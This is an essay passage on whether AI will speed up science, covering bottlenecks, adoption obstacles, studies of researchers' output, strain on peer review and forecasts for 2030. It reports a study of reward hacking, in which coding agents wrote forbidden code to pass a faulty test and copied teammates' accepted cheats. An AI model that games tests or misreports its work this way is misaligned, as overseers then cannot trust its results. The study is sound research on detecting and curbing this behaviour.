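Nobody has good figures for s across science. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett roughly estimated it for one occupation. They looked at 14 tasks that American medical scientists do and judged that six, such as writing papers and grant applications, required only abstract reasoning. The others needed manual work, equipment or a lot of coordination with people. If every task took equally long, which they surely don't, s would be 43% and AI could make the work at most 1.75 times as fast. A theoretical physicist would be much nearer the bottom row of the table.

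The formula gives the time one unchanged project takes from start to finish, but scientists can also run more projects at once. If the experiments in the example need no supervision, a researcher with four months of desk work per project can finish three projects a year. With 0.4 months of desk work per project, the same researcher could finish 30. Each project would still take 6.4 months, and the laboratory would need room for 15 experiments at a time instead of one or two. A laboratory could do this with dishes of cells, but not with a telescope that a whole field shares.

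AI can also shorten the slow part by helping scientists choose better experiments. If its advice made half of the experiments unnecessary, the project would take 3.4 months, almost three times as fast as before. Scientists may also pick different questions when desk research becomes quick. For example, an epidemiologist might reanalyse old hospital records instead of spending two years recruiting patients. This raises s, though the questions that old records can answer may not be the most important ones.

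### Four tests for using AI in research

A model that can do a task in principle may still be of little use to a scientist. Epoch AI considers four things that could prevent scientists from using AI: unreliable results, a poor fit with existing work, cost, and a lack of specialist data.

Reliability matters most where errors are expensive or hard to find. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, checking the AI's answer takes c hours, and the answer is right with probability p. If a scientist redoes every wrong answer by hand, the task takes this long on average:

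c + (1 − p) × T

AI saves time on a task only if checking its work takes less time than doing the task by hand multiplied by the probability that the AI gets it right. If a task takes ten hours by hand and AI gets it right 80% of the time, a one-hour check brings the average down to three hours, including the time spent redoing the task when the AI is wrong. With a seven-hour check, the average is nine hours, and the AI is hardly worth using.

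How well an AI tool fits into research depends on how much else has to change when scientists adopt it. A biochemist who can predict a protein's shape may skip some experiments but then has to work out which ones are still necessary. This is harder because a laboratory may need months to learn whether the new routine works.

Cost looks like the smallest obstacle. The world has about three billion workers, who work about a third of the time, and computers could handle roughly a quarter of their tasks. Giving each worker the equivalent of one H100 during those tasks would take 250 million chips, less than half of the 600 million that Epoch AI projects for 2030. Specialist data is a bigger obstacle wherever someone has to run an experiment or install a sensor to get it.

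Epoch AI rated five uses of AI in 2025:

| Use | Reliability | Fit with existing work | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | Clearly fine | Clearly fine | Clearly fine | Clearly fine |
| Mathematics | Fine | Uncertain | Clearly fine | Fine |
| Weather prediction | Uncertain | Clearly fine | Fine | Fine |
| Desk research in biology | Obstacle | Fine | Clearly fine | Fine |
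| Predicting molecules | Clear obstacle | Clearly fine | Clearly fine | Clear obstacle |

These are judgements, and the one about mathematics already looks too cautious. Epoch AI was unsure about it because mathematicians might have to start writing formal proofs, but AI now writes them. Epoch AI's more general expectation, that the physical parts of research will have advanced proportionally less than the digital parts by 2030, has held up better.

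### What has happened to scientists' output

The largest study of scientists who use AI, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), covers 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. The team trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI as a research method, and it found about 311,000. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations, and led their first project 1.37 years sooner.

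As a group, the same papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues mapped each paper as a point, with papers on similar subjects close together, then drew samples and measured how far the outermost paper was from the centre. This distance was 4.6% shorter for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than usual, which suggests that researchers were crowding around popular results without building on each other's work. The most likely reason is that scientists use AI where data is plentiful. Most of these papers used older kinds of machine learning, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of chatbots or agents.

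Scientists choose whether to use AI, and that choice alone can produce a large gap in output between users and non-users. Suppose half of all scientists write one paper a year and half write five. If a tenth of the first group and half of the second use AI, and it has no effect on their output, users will average 4.3 papers a year and non-users 2.4. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage for AI users when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they could not fully establish the cause.

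Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied chatbots specifically. They collected 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, and used a program to detect abstracts with the word patterns of GPT-3.5. They assumed that each author started using AI when their first flagged abstract appeared. Afterwards, authors' output was 36% higher in an archive for mathematics, physics and computer science, 53% higher in one for biology and 60% higher in one for social science. The gain was largest, at 89%, for biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions, who probably save the most effort when a model writes their English.

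*Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) identifies a flaw in that way of dating adoption. The month before an author's first flagged paper cannot contain a flagged paper, and months with few papers are more likely to meet that condition, so the comparison starts from an unusually low point. If a detector flags a share p of papers at random, and authors post papers at random times, later output will look 1 ÷ (1 − p) times as high. At p = 15%, output appears to rise 18% even though it hasn't changed. When Renault and colleagues flagged abstracts that contained ordinary words such as "data" or "find", they got about the same rise as with an AI detector.

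The original team replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), acknowledging the error but arguing that it explained only part of the result. With random flags at the same rate as the detector's, a gap of about 13% remained. A more conservative comparison left 7%, and a simple before-and-after comparison gave 17% to 25%. The first estimates of 36% to 60% were therefore probably much too high. The team does not claim that AI caused any of the gap, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that nobody has established how much of the extra output is due to AI.

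Surveys of scientists don't settle the question either. In one by the publisher Elsevier, reported in *How AI is transforming researchers’ daily work*, 58% said AI already saved them time. But the programmers in METR's first trial also believed AI had saved them time, when it had not.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment, which avoids the problem that researchers who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In 2024, the team emailed AI-written feedback on about 15,500 preprints to their authors and sent none for a similar number. Authors who got feedback posted 12.6% more revisions within a month than the comparison group. Few authors revise that quickly, so this was only one extra revision for every 200 papers. The effects were clearest among less experienced authors and those outside English-speaking countries.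 Some authors may have revised simply because they got an email, and the experiment did not measure whether the papers improved.

It is also uncertain whether newer AI narrows the range of topics scientists study. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 and found that most trends continued after ChatGPT appeared. The range of topics was flat in mathematics and physics, and in computer science it had been shrinking since well before 2022. It seemed to shrink faster in biomedicine, but much of that came from standard paragraphs on licensing and author roles, which make papers look more alike in a computer analysis. An average over all papers could hide a change among the heaviest users of AI, and the data end in 2025, when agents that do whole research tasks had barely arrived.

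### The load on peer review

Before a journal publishes a paper, it asks other scientists to check it, usually without pay. Achim (2026) collects figures on this growing workload in *The Verification Bottleneck*. Submissions to Elsevier's journals rose about 20% in 2025, to more than 4.2 million, and those to Springer Nature rose more than 30%, to 3.1 million. By comparison, the number of scientific papers grew by 4% to 6% a year during most of the twentieth century.

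Peer reviewers have not kept up with the demand for reviews. In one large submission system, scientists accepted 43% of invitations to review in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so the number accepted probably grew only a little.

Editors can also no longer rely on clear, sophisticated writing as a sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that papers with more complex language were more likely to get into a journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. Editors may instead rely more on famous names and universities, which would hurt the outsiders whom AI helps with writing.

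In Achim's mathematical model, research becomes easier to produce but not to check. Editors cannot see how good a researcher is, but they can see how ambitious a paper is. At first, ambitious papers take too much effort for weak researchers to write, so ambition is a sign of quality. As writing gets easier, weak researchers can imitate strong ones. Editors can respond by demanding even more ambitious papers, but these take longer to review. Past some point, reviewers confirm no more knowledge than before and may confirm less. Reviewers who find less of value then volunteer less time, which makes the problem worse.

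Suppose reviewers can check 100 papers a year. If half of the submissions are sound, the reviewers confirm 50 results. If submissions multiply and only a fifth are sound, they confirm 20, even though the total number of sound papers may have risen.

The result depends on editors being unable to recognise quality. If they could, making research easier to produce would never reduce the amount of confirmed knowledge in the model. Better checking tools would also help, and AI may supply some, such as tools that rerun an analysis or compare each claim with the data. Computers already check proofs easily in mathematics, but people still do much of the checking in other fields. In a survey cited by Achim, 46% of scientists who save time with AI said they spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

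### When AI agents copy each other's cheating

Checking gets harder if the AI systems doing the research learn to pass the check without doing the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test how this behavior spreads. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, as if a test for an adding program required 2 + 2 to equal 5. A correct program would fail. An agent could submit it anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, which the instructions forbade, by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

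When agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw a cheat in the record still went on to cheat. The habit also carried over when agents moved on to a new problem, where the record was empty. Among those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated there too, against 32% of the others. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

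Warnings sharply reduced cheating in one experiment. A single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 cheated after an honest agent posted a warning, and two after a second warning. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

Every cheat that the faulty test accepted counted as a success, so the teams that cheated most would have looked the most productive. Research has faulty tests too. Many journals prefer results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. An agent that runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise has a 64% chance of finding at least one such result. If it reports only that one, and a thousand other agents learn to do the same from a shared record, the literature will grow quickly without adding to knowledge.

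Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Nobody has measured how often cheating spreads this way among agents doing real research. Still, a laboratory that runs many agents should probably not let them all read the same record, because agreement among agents that have read the same record is weak evidence that a result is right.

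### How far progress could speed up

Dario Amodei made the best-known optimistic forecast in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Those five to ten years begin when AI is smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, so even if that happened in 2027, much of the gain would come after 2030.

Progress would have to be about ten times as fast. By the bottleneck formula, even instant desk research could achieve that only if it made up at least 90% of the work, which it does not in biology. Amodei expects the speedup to come from better choices and more parallel work instead. He thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or method of measurement, and that enough clever researchers could find such tools much sooner. The CRISPR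 gene-editing tool, for example, came 25 years after biologists first noticed the repeats in bacterial DNA. But extra intelligence would not have removed all of that delay, because biologists had to sequence enough viruses before they could recognise where the DNA between the repeats came from.

Falling research productivity is a reason for caution. In a 2020 paper, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured this productivity by dividing the growth that research produces by the number of researchers, and found that it had fallen almost everywhere they looked. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years. At that rate, a single 1.56-fold speed-up would make up for about eight years of decline, and a tenfold speed-up for about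 43. AI therefore has to keep improving to keep science moving faster. This is easier than it sounds as long as computing power more than doubles each year, but only for research that needs little besides computing power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further and argue that AI could slow science down. They point out that the number of papers has grown exponentially while progress, as far as anyone can measure it, has not, so producing papers is probably not the bottleneck. Requarth's *AI won’t fix a broken system* quotes them comparing faster paper production to "adding lanes to a highway" when the delay is at a tollbooth. They also worry that scientists will settle for accurate predictions without understanding, much as astronomers once predicted the planets' positions fairly well using models with the Earth at the centre.

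The figures on peer review support the first part of this argument. The argument is less convincing as a forecast for every field, because AI can also help people read, check and explain results. The outcome depends on whether journals and funders reward that work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that scientists were calling for such rewards long before AI.

Erdil and Barnett question how much scientific research matters to the economy. They estimate that research and development accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% yearly growth in American labour productivity since 1988, or roughly 20%. About half of the growth came from giving workers more machines and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, experience and the spread of existing ideas. On these figures, doubling the contribution of research would raise productivity growth only from 1.9% to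 2.3% a year. Since the economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, they expect AI to create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs.

One objection is that the 20% understates what research contributes over the long run, because somebody had to invent the machines before companies could buy more of them. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research explained all growth in efficiency, as Bloom and colleagues assume, output would respond only half as strongly to research spending as to labour. Other economists expect little from either route. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by 0.66% in total over a decade, though that figure predates most of the abilities models gained in 2026.

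Erdil and Barnett are talking about economic value, so they could be right even if AI makes many important discoveries. But they disagree with Amodei about the order of events. They expect AI to take over a large share of ordinary work before it can fully replace scientists, and think it will then speed up science mainly by building the equipment and infrastructure that experiments need. If so, the job market would change very visibly before medicine sped up greatly.

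### What people expect by 2030

In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of the company's employees who answered expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve. Like the founders of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's staff can see unreleased models but have a stake in rapid progress. Both groups answered in August, before the autumn's mathematical results.

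The much later dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel do not contradict the staff's view, because beating top professionals in every desk job is a much harder test than making one great discovery. A model could make a Nobel-level discovery in 2029 while most laboratories worked at nearly their old speed.

Nobel Prizes are unlikely to show by 2030 how much AI has sped up science as a whole, because the committees often wait decades to see which discoveries last. The prize for AlphaFold was unusually quick, coming only a few years after the work.
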